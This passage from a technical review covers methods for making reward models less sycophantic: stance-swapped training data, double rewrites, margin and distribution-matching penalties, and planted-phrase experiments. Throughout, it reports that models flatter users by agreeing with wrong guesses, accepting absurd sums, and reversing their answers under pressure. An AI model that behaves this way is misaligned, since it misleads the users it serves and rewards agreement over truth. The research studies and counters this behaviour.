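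These edits change something that should affect the label, and they flip the label to match. A stance swap keeps the label because the user's stance should not affect it, which makes Garg and colleagues' identity swaps a closer precedent. A reward model needs both kinds of edit, since keeping the label makes it less sensitive to irrelevant changes and flipping the label makes it more sensitive to relevant ones.

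Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to user opinions in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, training the assistant itself rather than a reward model. They turned the labels in 17 public text datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. Each prompt introduced an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, then asked the model whether it agreed with the claim. The professor's name, age and universities were also random, as was the order of the answer options. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

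Because Wei and colleagues made the user's opinion random, a model that always agreed with the user would be right about half the time. That balance holds across their dataset, but they didn't necessarily give the same claim to users on both sides. A stance swap presents each question with both opinions, so every question is balanced. This matters most in small datasets, where random opinions can correlate with the truth by chance.

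Wei and colleagues also removed claims the model could not judge correctly when no opinion was present. They reasoned that a model cannot learn that a claim's truth is independent of the user's opinion if it does not know whether the claim is true, and may learn to answer randomly instead. They filtered 100,000 examples separately for each model, then mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one. They trained Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

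On questions with no agreed answer, drawn from politics, philosophy and language research, the trained models matched the user's opinion 4.7 to 10.0 percent less often. The researchers also tested absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, even models that rejected these sums when asked neutrally tended to accept them if the user did. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them almost every time, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with all of them. The 62-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect when the training data was fully filtered and erratic when it wasn't filtered.

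However, the sums were always wrong, so a model that had learned to disagree with every user would also have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues did not test correct sums because their models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize them even without a user opinion. The filter also has a drawback for reward models: it keeps only what the model already knows, so it would remove many of the hard questions, on which Sharma and colleagues found raters most vulnerable to a persuasive wrong answer.

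Later work on reward models has mostly edited the responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers added features such as jargon and vagueness to rejected responses so that a reward model would learn to score those features lower. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead keeps two answers, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so training penalizes a reward model that still scores the one with bullet points higher.

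### When a rewrite changes too much

A line of code can swap "A" for "B" in a template, but real messages have to be rewritten by a language model or a person. Language models tend to change more than the stance. They correct spelling and grammar, and may make a blunt user sound polite.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in rewrites of responses. They wanted to measure how much an attribute such as positive sentiment or length affects a reward model's score. A language model asked to change only that attribute may also fix typos, and the difference between the original's score and the rewrite's score then includes the effect of better spelling.

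Their solution was to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite changes the attribute, and the second changes it back. Both versions have now been through the language model, so both should have clean spelling. Write Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of response y without the attribute and Re(y, 1) for one with it. For a response that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) ),

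and for one that lacks it, the estimate is

R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) ).

Averaging these differences over a dataset gives the attribute's effect on the score, written R here. Neither formula includes the original text's score.

To check the method, the researchers chose an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that began with one. One such review scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more misleading as the researchers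 added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for stances. A language model asked to write a message from a user who believes something false may add "I might be wrong, but", and leave it out when the user is right. The two rewrites would then differ in confidence as well as stance, and rewriting twice would not cancel the difference.

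Reber and colleagues designed RATE for measurement, but imperfect rewrites could also undermine training. If all the original messages come from people who guessed correctly and a language model writes all the swapped ones, a reward model could lower its loss by rewarding agreement in messages that look human and disagreement in messages that look machine-written. It would fit the training set well but remain sycophantic toward real users. Rewriting the swapped messages back to the original stance, so that machine-written messages express both stances, would remove the incentive to reward disagreement in them. To remove the bias on human-looking text, the dataset also needs messages written by people who guessed wrong, or edits small enough to leave the rest of the message unchanged.

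The extra rewrites are cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, whereas Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers 65 cents per revision.

### Edits that the dataset leaves out

A dataset built entirely from sentences like "I think it is A" may not help when a user asks, "Why do people keep saying the capital isn't Sydney?" The best evidence for this concern comes from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021). Joshi and He sorted the edits in Kaushik and colleagues' sentence-pair data by type. Some edits inserted words, some replaced individual words, and others added or removed a negation. They trained models on one type at a time and tested them on the others, always with 1,400 examples.

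Compared with training on unedited examples, training on insertions raised a model's accuracy on new insertions from 74.9 to 79.3 percent. But it lowered accuracy on word replacements from 75.2 to 67.8 percent and on negations from 69.3 to 55.0 percent.

The pattern had exceptions. Training on phrase replacements transferred fairly well, probably because that category includes many smaller edits. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. Joshi and He also found that increasing the variety of edits improved accuracy on a different dataset, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

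In a simple linear model, augmentation can do harm when an edit flips the label but leaves a useful feature unchanged, because that feature then appears with both labels and starts to look irrelevant. If the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the useful signal, measured by squared strength, the augmented model can have a larger error than one trained without augmentation. This result assumes specific distributions and does not give a threshold for real text.

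It also concerns edits that flip the label, so it does not apply directly to stance swaps. Keeping the label while changing "I think it is A" to "I think it is B" gives a reward model no reason to discount other useful features. The model is more likely to ignore only this sentence and continue to reward agreement with stances expressed in other ways. Wei and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their largest improvements came on the two tests whose prompts most resembled the training template. Mohsin and colleagues found more encouraging transfer when training assistants on explicit claims of authority. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on prompts in which the user suggested an answer, a form of pressure absent from the training data.

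The natural precaution is to vary the edits. Jiang and colleagues rotated among three phrasings for each side, such as "I prefer" and "I am considering". The prompts in *SWAYed by False Premises* go further by attaching opposite assumptions to the same debate question, so the framing conveys the stance.

### Choosing between a swap and a removal

Some questions have an obvious opposite stance, but many do not. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, wrote both sides of 25 topics and presented each side to a Llama model as the user's opinion. The topics fall into four groups:

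| Type of topic | Example of the two stances | What a copied label can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric opinion | Cats are better than dogs / dogs are better than cats | The quality of the reasoning, or a tie |
| Asymmetric opinion | Remote work is better / office work is better | The quality of the reasoning, or a tie |
| Common misconception | Humans use 10 percent of their brains / humans use most of their brains | The evidence |
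| Settled fact | The Earth is flat / the Earth is round | The answer |

The last column is an inference about training data, since Buchan used the topics only to test an assistant. All four types have a usable opposite, but only the two factual types have a correct answer that carries over to the swapped version. If the labels for cats and dogs always favored the response praising cats, the reward model would learn an arbitrary preference for cats.

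Testing both sides also helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable opinion. The Llama model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with users who preferred films, which suggests a stable opinion. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93 percent. Buchan reduced this agreement on matters of taste by altering the model's internal activations, but the change also reduced agreement with correct statements of settled fact by 20 percent. A test that used only false statements would have missed that side effect.

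Removing the stance, rather than swapping it, allows a comparison between a user with a stance and a user with none. Jiang and colleagues used removal to measure how a model answers before anyone tries to influence it. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept a choice for a given model only if at least 80 percent of that model's answers agreed. About 95 percent of the model-choice pairs passed this filter. They then started a new conversation in which the user preferred the opposite answer, and the models reversed their answers between 5 and 56 percent of the time.

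*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a similar test based on personal stories from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It asks each question in three neutral phrasings, so that a reaction to one wording is less likely to be mistaken for a stable view. In a case about not tipping on a takeaway order, the assistant sided with the customer in 14 of 15 neutral answers, but opposed the customer in 4 of 5 after the user took the opposite view.

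Removing the user's opinion works even when a topic lacks two equally natural sides, but it requires a sensible neutral version of the prompt. "Is remote work good or bad?" is already neutral, while "Why is remote work such a disaster?" has to be reworded and may no longer be quite the same question. Removal also shortens the prompt and changes its form. Fein and colleagues found that even a correct suggestion could make reward models less accurate, so a difference between the two versions may partly reflect the extra sentence. Swapping one guess for another of equal length avoids that problem.

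Adding only a no-stance version of the original row, in which the user correctly guesses B, still leaves training favoring agreement. The margins are a + b for the original and a for the no-stance version, where b is the agreement bonus, so a positive b lowers the loss. With a = 1, the total loss is 0.39 with a 1.5-point bonus and 0.63 without one, even though every label is correct. If the labels were noisy and B won 73 percent of the time in both versions, the best fit would be a margin of 1 in each, with no bonus. But on clean factual data where users are mostly right, only rows with a mistaken user directly penalize agreement.

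## Which training objectives enforce the invariance?

Training on swapped copies makes agreement with the user a poor predictor of the label, but the reward model can remain somewhat sensitive to the user's stance. Developers can add a term to the loss that penalizes this sensitivity. Other objectives need no swapped text. They rely on statistical patterns that an invariant reward model should produce in ordinary data, and these patterns depend on how the data was generated.

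### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied text classifiers whose predictions should not depend on some feature Z of the text. Write X for the input, Y for the label and X(z) for the input that would have existed if Z had been z, with all else fixed. For a predictor f, counterfactual invariance means that changing Z alone never changes the output:

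f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For a reward model, X is a prompt with a response, Y is whether raters chose that response, and Z might be the user's stance or an agreeable opening phrase.

X⊥ is the part of the input that would have been the same whatever the value of Z. Veitch and colleagues show that a predictor is invariant exactly when its output depends only on X⊥. In the example about Australia's capital, X⊥ contains the question and the responses "It is A" and "It is B", but not the user's guess. In real conversations, however, an assistant may write its responses after reading the guess. A different guess might then have led to different responses, so the responses would fall partly outside X⊥.

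Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor that is invariant to a variable Z can use only variables that Z does not influence. If Z influences every variable, the predictor has to be a constant. A stance swap avoids this problem by changing the user's words and holding the responses fixed, which is a narrower counterfactual than replaying the whole conversation with a different user.

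An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each conversation, so nobody can check the definition on it directly. But invariance does imply that the predictions are statistically independent of Z, sometimes only after separating the data by label:

| How the data arose | Example | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the text | A reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes the review; Z is the film's genre | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |
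| The text influences the label, and an unseen cause affects both Z and the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; people who buy books write happier reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily; Z is the review's sentiment | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The text influences the label, and the dataset includes examples selectively, based on Z and the label | A site keeps negative reviews only if many readers found them helpful | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |

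The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label.

Veitch and colleagues enforce these conditions by penalizing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the predictions for different values of Z. MMD measures the distance between two distributions by finding the function in a family of smooth functions whose average differs most between them. For the usual families, it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The marginal penalty compares all predictions with Z = 0 to all predictions with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label and sums the results.

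A penalty that doesn't match the data's causal structure can make a classifier less invariant. In one test, Veitch and colleagues planted a marker in product reviews by altering common words like "the", in data where the label influences the text. They switched the marker and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty, which matches this structure, cut the rate to 1.4 percent. With the marginal penalty, the rate never fell below 2.8 percent, and strong versions of the penalty badly hurt accuracy. On real reviews with the same causal structure, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

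### Why independence is not enough

Every invariant predictor satisfies the matching condition in the table, but so do many that are not invariant. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for agreeing with the user on science questions and 1 point for disagreeing on history questions, and the data contain equal numbers of each. Among both agreeing and disagreeing responses, half score 1 and half score 0. The two distributions are identical, so an MMD penalty would be zero, yet reversing the user's stance would change the score of every response.

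Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often an intervention on Z would change the prediction. For example, suppose a binary prediction is positive half the time when Z = 0 and half the time when Z = 1. These frequencies are consistent with a prediction that never changes when Z changes, always changes, or changes some of the time.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but the matching penalty still reduced sensitivity in their experiments. A reward model can score any text, so developers who train without swapped prompts can still use a few hundred of them to test the trained model.

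### Duplicated pairs fix the sign of the margin

When swapped text is available, the simplest objective is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on both versions of each pair. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* did this for identity statements. For each preference pair, the researchers added three copies with randomly sampled pairs of statements about, for example, gender. They gave each copy the original label, assuming that the statements did not change which response people would prefer.

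The copied label specifies only that the same response should win in both versions. A reward model with margins of 7.5 and 4.5 ranks the responses correctly in both, as does one with a margin of 6 in each. For the same average margin, the loss is lower when the two margins are equal, but the difference shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the earlier calculation with a correctness score a and an agreement bonus b, removing a bonus of b = 1.5 lowers the total loss on the two versions by 0.43 when a = 1, but by only 0.007 when a = 6.

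The remaining bonus can still affect the assistant. Suppose the starting policy gives the right answer 5 percent of the time to users who suggest a wrong one. Training with β = 1 raises this to 83 percent if the margin is 4.5 and to 96 percent if the margin is 6.

### Penalizing a change in the margin

A direct remedy is to penalize the difference between the two margins. Write m for the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one in the original prompt and m′ for the margin in the swapped prompt. The loss becomes

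Loss = −log σ(m) − log σ(m′) + λ (m − m′)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With margins of a + b and a − b, the last term equals 4λb², however large a is. For the 1.5-point bonus, even λ = 0.01 adds 0.09 to the loss, more than ten times the pressure from duplication alone when a = 6.

The closest early precedent is the counterfactual logit pairing that Garg and colleagues used for toxicity classifiers. A logit is the number that a classifier turns into a probability with the function σ. Their loss adds the average absolute difference between a comment's logit g(x) and the logit of a copy with another identity term:

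Loss = classification loss + λ · average of |g(x) − g(x′)|.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the input to σ is the margin, so pairing logits in a reward model means pairing margins. Garg and colleagues compared logit pairing with duplicated examples and with "blindness", which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. They reported that blindness and logit pairing addressed the unfairness, but did not claim this for duplication.

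Blindness could also work for stances in principle, with developers deleting the user's opinion from every prompt before scoring. This guarantees invariance to the deleted words, but the deletion would have to work on every prompt the reward model scores. Garg and colleagues point out that a placeholder cannot handle differences that span several words, such as between "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Loaded questions would pose the same problem.

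#### Scores or margins?

A simpler penalty would compare the raw scores of each response across the swap. This matches the equality that Harry and colleagues tested, but it penalizes harmless offsets. For example, the earlier reward model subtracts 2 points from every response when the user guesses A and adds 4 when the user guesses B. Each response's score changes by 6 points, so the squared penalty is 36, even though the margins don't change. A penalty on the squared change in the margin is 0 for this model and 9 for the biased model from the same example, whose margins are −0.5 and +2.5.

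Demir and colleagues ran into this problem when they penalized the squared difference between an assistant's average scores under two prompts that mention different demographic groups. Offsets between the prompts also affect that difference, so it may reflect only the scale of the scores. They solved this by editing the responses to one prompt to fit the other, then comparing both sets of scores under the same prompt. Their penalty trains the assistant and leaves the reward model unchanged.

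Raw scores cause less trouble when the edit changes only the response. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and a paraphrase ỹ. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate each response on several scales, so the model learned from numerical ratings s instead of preference pairs:

Loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

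Both responses answer the same prompt, so any offset tied to the prompt cancels. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the paraphrases as extra examples with the same rating, replacing the last term with (r(x, ỹ) − s)². This is a fairly clean test of whether a consistency penalty helps more than the extra examples alone.

They tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, and on versions altered in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations added typos or quotation marks, and others swapped the formatting of two mathematical answers. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and the percentage points lost after the alterations.

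| Type of question | Original accuracy: standard | Original accuracy: duplicates | Original accuracy: penalty | Loss: standard | Loss: duplicates | Loss: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

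The penalty beat duplication in every category, but accuracy on the original questions was slightly lower. Accuracy on the altered questions rose in every category except safety, where it fell from 75.3 to 73.1 percent. Most of the benefit came from alterations the model had never trained on. Paraphrasing itself still lowered accuracy. The loss barely changed for difficult chat, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and rose for reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5. This may be because the test paraphrased both prompts and responses, while the training paraphrased only responses.

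The improvement carried over to the text that the reward model selected. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a model on such responses. A Llama model acting as judge preferred the penalized reward model's results to the standard reward model's in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59 percent. The comparison did not include duplication, so it does not show whether duplication would have done as well.

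These results are encouraging for stance swaps, but the analogy is loose because a stance swap edits the prompt, and Wu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that paraphrasing prompts worked less well. No published reward model appears to have been trained with a paired-margin penalty on user stance. The closest work may be that of Choi and others, cited by Demir and colleagues, which trains reward models under fairness constraints, including counterfactual fairness.

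A margin penalty doesn't need preference labels. A developer could take two responses to a request for feedback on a business plan, change the user's stated opinion of the plan, and penalize any change in the margin without deciding which response is better. The reward model would still need labeled pairs from elsewhere to learn which responses are good.

#### Other uses of the same difference

A margin should still change when a relevant fact changes. *PACT* (2026) trains a model to pick from a fixed set of decisions using pairs of cases in which one edited fact changes the correct decision. It adds the loss log(1 + e^(t − d)), where d is the change in the margin between the two decisions and t is a target. This loss falls as the margin moves further in the right direction. A constant preference for one decision cancels out of d, so it cannot lower the loss. Developers could use the same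 calculation to make a reward model respond to evidence, by penalizing changes in the margin when only the stance differs and rewarding them when a relevant fact differs.

*DynaCF* uses changes in the margin to decide how much each example should count. Its score for an example, S, is the average change in the margin when surface features of the chosen response change, plus an extra amount for each change that makes the rejected response win. The example's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is then

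w = max( w_min, 1 − γS ),

where γ controls the strength of the effect and w_min, set to 0.1, keeps every example in the training data. This weakens the lesson from suspicious examples, but unlike a penalty, it never pushes the two margins together.

Computing S once, before training, lowered accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 69.0 to 66.4 percent, because an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts. Recomputing S throughout training raised accuracy to 73.1 percent.

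### Matching scores between groups of responses

Writing a swapped version of a text can be difficult. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response of length 100, which is hard to turn into an otherwise identical response of length 50. Their causal reward model therefore uses the MMD penalties of Veitch and colleagues. It sorts responses into groups by the spurious feature, such as short, medium and long, and adds a penalty for each pair of groups whose scores have different distributions:

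Loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD( scores in group i, scores in group j ).

The paper also describes the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, although its final formula uses the scores. Either way, each response needs a label for the feature but no edited copy. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. For demographic bias, Wang and colleagues merged similar terms into 60 groups, partly so that each training batch would hold enough examples of each group. Those 60 groups make 1,770 pairs.

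The unconditional version compares all responses in one group with all responses in another. Wang and colleagues derive it from a causal diagram in which the spurious feature directly influences the raters' choices. The conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen responses, and rejected responses only with rejected ones. Wang and colleagues introduce it because developers mostly care about how well a model produces responses like the chosen ones.

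#### How the unconditional penalty can punish a perfect scorer

The planted-bias experiment with "Yes, you are right." shows how much the choice of training objective matters. For example, in 100 pairs, the phrase appears in the chosen response in 80 and in the rejected response in 20. An ideal scorer ignores the phrase and gives every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0.

An unbiased scorer gives every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, with or without the phrase. Of the 100 responses with the phrase, 80 are chosen, so their average score is 0.8. Of the 100 without it, 20 are chosen, so their average is 0.2. The unconditional penalty counts this gap as bias. The conditional penalty is zero because it compares scores separately within the chosen and rejected groups, where the phrase makes no difference.

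Trying to remove the gap makes the scorer worse. Suppose a response gets a points for being the better one and w points for containing the phrase. The average scores are 0.8a + w with the phrase and 0.2a without it, so they are equal when w = −0.6a. The reward model would then give responses lower scores for agreeing. Matching the full distributions, as MMD requires, is even worse. If the score depends only on quality and the phrase, the distributions match exactly only when the margin is zero in all 100 pairs, and the reward model then learns nothing from the preference data. In practice λ is finite, so training reaches a compromise between matching the distributions and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss.

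In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the conditional version suppressed the phrase more effectively, and the theory of Veitch and colleagues explains why. Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase after they knew which response was chosen, using a random draw that depended only on the label. Among responses with the same label, the phrase is therefore unrelated to quality.

#### The same calculation for real agreement

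A similar problem arises without any planted phrase. If users are right 80 percent of the time, the correct response agrees with them 80 percent of the time, so an ideal scorer again averages 0.8 on agreeing responses and 0.2 on disagreeing ones. The conditional penalty would not penalize that scorer, but only if raters always choose the correct response.

Suppose instead that raters choose the correct response 90 percent of the time when it agrees with the user and 60 percent of the time when it does not. Some of the chosen responses are then wrong answers that raters chose for agreeing with the user. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, and the table shows the average scores from a scorer that gives 1 to the correct response and 0 to the incorrect one.

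| Invented dataset | All responses: agree | All responses: disagree | Chosen responses: agree | Chosen responses: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users right 80% of the time, accurate raters | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Users right 50% of the time, biased raters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Users right 80% of the time, biased raters | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Stance-swapped copies with accurate labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

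When raters are accurate and users are mostly right, only the conditional penalty leaves the ideal scorer unpenalized. When raters favor agreement and users are right half the time, only the unconditional penalty does. When raters favor agreement and users are mostly right, both penalties push the reward model away from the correct scores. This last case is probably the most realistic, since it matches the preference data in which raters favored agreement and most users made valid claims.

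Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that X⊥, the part of the input that the feature does not affect, is also unrelated to the feature in the data. If correct answers tend to agree with users, this assumption fails, and the penalty throws away useful information. Stance swapping removes this correlation by pairing every question with a user who is right and one who is wrong. But a developer who has both versions of each question can compare their margins directly and doesn't need to match distributions.

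### Limiting information about a labeled feature

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that distribution matching is too strict and can erase real differences in score between groups of responses. Wang and colleagues' penalty matches the score distributions of groups defined by the spurious feature. The paper misdescribes it as matching chosen responses to rejected ones, which would erase the preference signal. The objection still applies to the unconditional version when the feature is correlated with quality, as the planted phrase showed, but it is much weaker against the conditional version.

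Their alternative, DIR, uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. For a pair of responses with a bias label b, the goal is to

maximize I( predicted preference ; prompt and responses ) − λ · I( predicted preference ; b ).

The label describes the pair, for instance by recording whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Neither term is easy to compute, so DIR replaces each with a bound. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, Li and colleagues use the fact that the reward model computes its preference from its hidden states H, the internal numbers that feed into the final score. The preference cannot contain more information about b than H does, which gives

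I( predicted preference ; b ) ≤ I( H ; b ) ≤ E[ log q(b | H) ] − E[ log q(b̃ | H) ].

The classifier q is a small model trained to predict b from the hidden states, and b̃ is a label drawn at random from another pair. If the hidden states contain no information about the feature, the classifier does no better on the true labels than on the random ones, and the difference is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the reward model to reduce the difference. The loss printed in the paper has a minus sign in front of this difference, so minimizing it would increase the information about b. This looks like a typo, since the text describes the opposite aim.

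The bound's reliability depends on the quality of the classifier. The inequality holds in the stated direction when q matches the true probabilities, but a classifier that misses a subtle pattern would produce a low estimate even when plenty of information remains. The restriction is also stronger than margin invariance requires, because hidden states could represent the user's stance without affecting the final score.

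As written, DIR's objective penalizes the ideal scorer in the 80/20 example, but its implementation does not. If the two responses appear in random order, knowing which one contains the phrase predicts the correct preference 80 percent of the time, which is 0.28 bits of mutual information. The implementation, however, always subtracts the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's before passing the result to the classifier. For an ideal scorer that represents only quality, this difference is the same whichever response contains the phrase, so the penalty is zero. Fixing the order in effect conditions on the label, as the conditional MMD penalty does.

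Subtracting the hidden states has the further advantage of canceling any part of the representation that both responses to a prompt share, including an offset in the score, whereas Wang and colleagues compare scores across prompts with different offsets. But DIR has the same weakness as the conditional penalty when raters are biased. When wrong answers win by agreeing with the user, the quality difference between the chosen and rejected responses depends on which one agrees, so reducing the information about agreement also removes some information about quality.

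### Separating factors without naming the feature

Developers may not know in advance which features a reward model will exploit. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that doesn't require labels for any of these features. A language model computes a hidden state h for a prompt and response, and CausalRM encodes h as two sets of numbers. The causal factors z_c are supposed to hold what matters for quality, and the non-causal factors z_nc are supposed to hold everything else. The reward is a linear function of z_c alone.

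Four further components shape this division:

- A compression penalty limits how much information z_c keeps from h.
- A decoder has to reconstruct h from both sets of factors together, which prevents the encoder from simply discarding information.
- A second compression penalty keeps z_nc close to a standard normal distribution.
- An adversary, which is another small prediction head, tries to predict the preferred response from z_nc.

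The adversary learns to make good predictions while the encoder learns to make them impossible. A gradient reversal layer achieves this in a single training step by flipping the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. The complete objective, with L for each loss and λ for its weight, is

min over the reward model, max over the adversary:
L_pref + λ₁ L_compress(z_c) + λ₂ L_reconstruct + λ₃ L_compress(z_nc) − λ₄ L_adversary,

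where L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss computed from z_c.

This objective has no information about quality beyond the preference labels, so it can't identify a feature that predicts them as spurious. In the 80/20 dataset, a feature like "Yes, you are right." predicts the labels well, so the Bradley-Terry loss favors keeping the phrase in z_c. The adversary makes this more likely because it drives anything that predicts the preference out of z_nc. The compression penalty on z_c could push the phrase out, but storing whether the phrase is present takes very little information, probably less than storing an assessment of whether an answer is correct.

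The two sets of factors also come from the same hidden state, so the encoder can still copy the user's stance into z_c even when the reward doesn't use z_nc. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to sycophantic phrasing, so the method may help in practice, but the objective doesn't guarantee that the factors labeled causal are causal.

### What each objective needs

| Objective | Swapped text? | Label for the feature? | What it restricts |
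|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated pairs | Yes | No | Which response wins in each version |
| Paired-margin penalty | Yes | No | How much the margin changes across versions |
| Unconditional MMD (Wang and colleagues) | No | Yes, for each response | Differences in score distributions between groups |
| Conditional MMD (Wang and colleagues) | No | Yes, for each response | The same differences, among responses with the same preference label |
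| DIR (Li and colleagues) | No | Yes, for each pair | Information about the feature in the hidden states |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | Which internal factors can affect the score |

In theory, the paired-margin penalty is the strongest option for stances, because it acts on the quantity that determines the assistant's behavior and does not depend on how often users are right. The usual reason for avoiding swapped text is also weaker here, because replacing "I think it is A" with "I think it is B" is much easier than halving a response's length without changing anything else. The main drawback is extra computation, since each example requires four scores instead of two.

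Methods that need only a label make more sense when the stance is hard to edit, as when a user reveals it gradually over a long conversation. A language model could read the conversation and label which response agrees with the user. But some labels would be wrong, and a penalty can remove only the agreement that the labels capture. The graders of the preference data discussed earlier often differed on which responses agreed inappropriately, so the choice of grader could noticeably change what the reward model learns to ignore.

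## Do these methods make reward models less sycophantic?

Researchers have tested several of these methods on what they call sycophancy and generally report success. But most of the experiments changed the wording of the responses and kept the user's stance the same. They mainly show whether a reward model can learn to ignore a flattering phrase, which is different from ignoring what the user believes.

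### Removing a planted phrase

Wang and colleagues ran their planted-bias experiment on 1,727 examples, with "Yes, you are right." in 80 percent of the chosen responses. They trained an ordinary reward model and two with the MMD penalties described earlier. They then trained a Llama-3 8B assistant with each reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled 50 responses to every test prompt and checked them for the phrase.

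The paper describes its measure in two incompatible ways, first as whether the phrase appears in any of the 50 responses, and then as the percentage of prompts for which all 50 responses are sycophantic. The two definitions imply very different rates of the phrase in a single response. The last two columns of the table show these rates, assuming every response has the same probability of containing the phrase.

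| Reward model | Reported rate | Single responses with the phrase, if the rate means "any" | Single responses with the phrase, if the rate means "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 5.1% | 99.8% |
| Unconditional MMD | 62.64% | 1.9% | 99.1% |
| Conditional MMD | 19.78% | 0.4% | 96.8% |

The "all" reading seems more likely. Before PPO, the assistant had already learned from the chosen responses, most of which began with the phrase, and Wang and colleagues note that it tended to produce the phrase by default. Training against a reward model that favors the phrase should not reduce its use to 5 percent. But if the rate does mean "all", the best result shows only that on about four-fifths of the prompts, at least one response in 50 left the phrase out. The probability surely varies between prompts, so the true frequency could be far below 96.8 percent, but we can't calculate it from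 the reported rate.

Under either definition, the conditional penalty suppressed the phrase more than the unconditional one did. It is much less clear that either penalty made the assistants less sycophantic, because the user is right in every prompt and "Yes, you are right" is therefore true. The reported results also don't include how often the assistants answered correctly or what they did when a user suggested a wrong answer.

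Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM, their method for separating causal from non-causal factors, by planting a different phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". This phrase signals compliance with a request without endorsing anything the user believes, and it fits equally well when the user has expressed no view. The paper calls it sycophantic phrasing, but a reward model that learned to favor it would have learned something closer to a formatting preference.

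Yang and colleagues planted a strong signal. They first fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B model on conversations in which 80 percent of the assistant's messages began with the phrase, so the reward models started from a network already biased toward it. They then added the phrase to 80 percent of the chosen responses and 20 percent of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF. If they added the phrase to each response independently, exactly one response had it in 68 percent of pairs, and that response was the chosen one in 94 percent of those pairs.

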